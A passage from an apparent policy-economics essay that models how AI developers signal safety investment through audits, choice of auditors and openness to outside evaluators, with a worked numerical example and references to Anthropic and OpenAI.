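If audits cover only model behaviour, an extreme stance would push effort towards the behaviour that auditors test and away from security and internal use. Supporting rules on model behaviour would also become a less informative signal, because the audience could check the behaviour directly. A careful developer would gain more by supporting rules on areas that auditors don't check, such as a requirement for security inspections, as long as a careless rival would find those rules harder to meet. Amodei's proposal that companies assess risks before using a model internally fits this prediction, but his convictions would explain it equally well.

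If developers choose their own auditors, careless developers should prefer lenient ones, so the audience would learn little from a good verdict unless it knew how strict the auditor was. Careful developers would then have a reason to publish their contracts with auditors and give up any veto. The choice of auditor would itself become a signal, perhaps a better one than a policy stance, because strict auditing is riskier for a developer with something to hide.

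A developer may also be able to commit to safety investment by opening itself to evaluation instead of taking an extreme policy position. Suppose one developer lets in an evaluator who reveals the state of its safeguards with probability 0.4, while its only rival reveals nothing. With the same costs as before, customers expect no effort from the rival. The open developer's expected quality is 0.133 and its payoff is 0.81, compared with a payoff of 0.50 if neither were open.

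If the open developer also took an extreme position, its expected quality would double to 0.267, but its payoff would fall to 0.65, because it would always lose when the evaluator found its safeguards unsound. Without the extreme position, it would have an even chance of winning in that case. A developer that cared only about winning customers would therefore let in evaluators and keep a popular position. Anthropic has let in evaluators but kept a stance that the federal government dislikes, which suggests either that it cares about something besides winning customers or that the audience it most wants to win likes the stance.

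The rival's payoff in this example is 0.17, but it can raise this to 0.47 by letting in an evaluator too, so the model predicts that openness will spread. Both developers then reach an expected quality of 0.213. This is better for customers than both developers copying an extreme position, which would leave effort unchanged. On the day Amodei made his promise, Altman promised to match it, as the model would predict. Audiences also seem to give credit for openness. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a high mark for risk assessment partly because the company worked with a range of outside testers.

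The prediction assumes that customers can tell how open each developer is. If they can't distinguish an evaluation by six people with an employee's access from a six-week project on a topic the company agreed to, a rival can offer the project and earn the same trust while risking much less. The more open developer would then have little commercial reason to stay that open.
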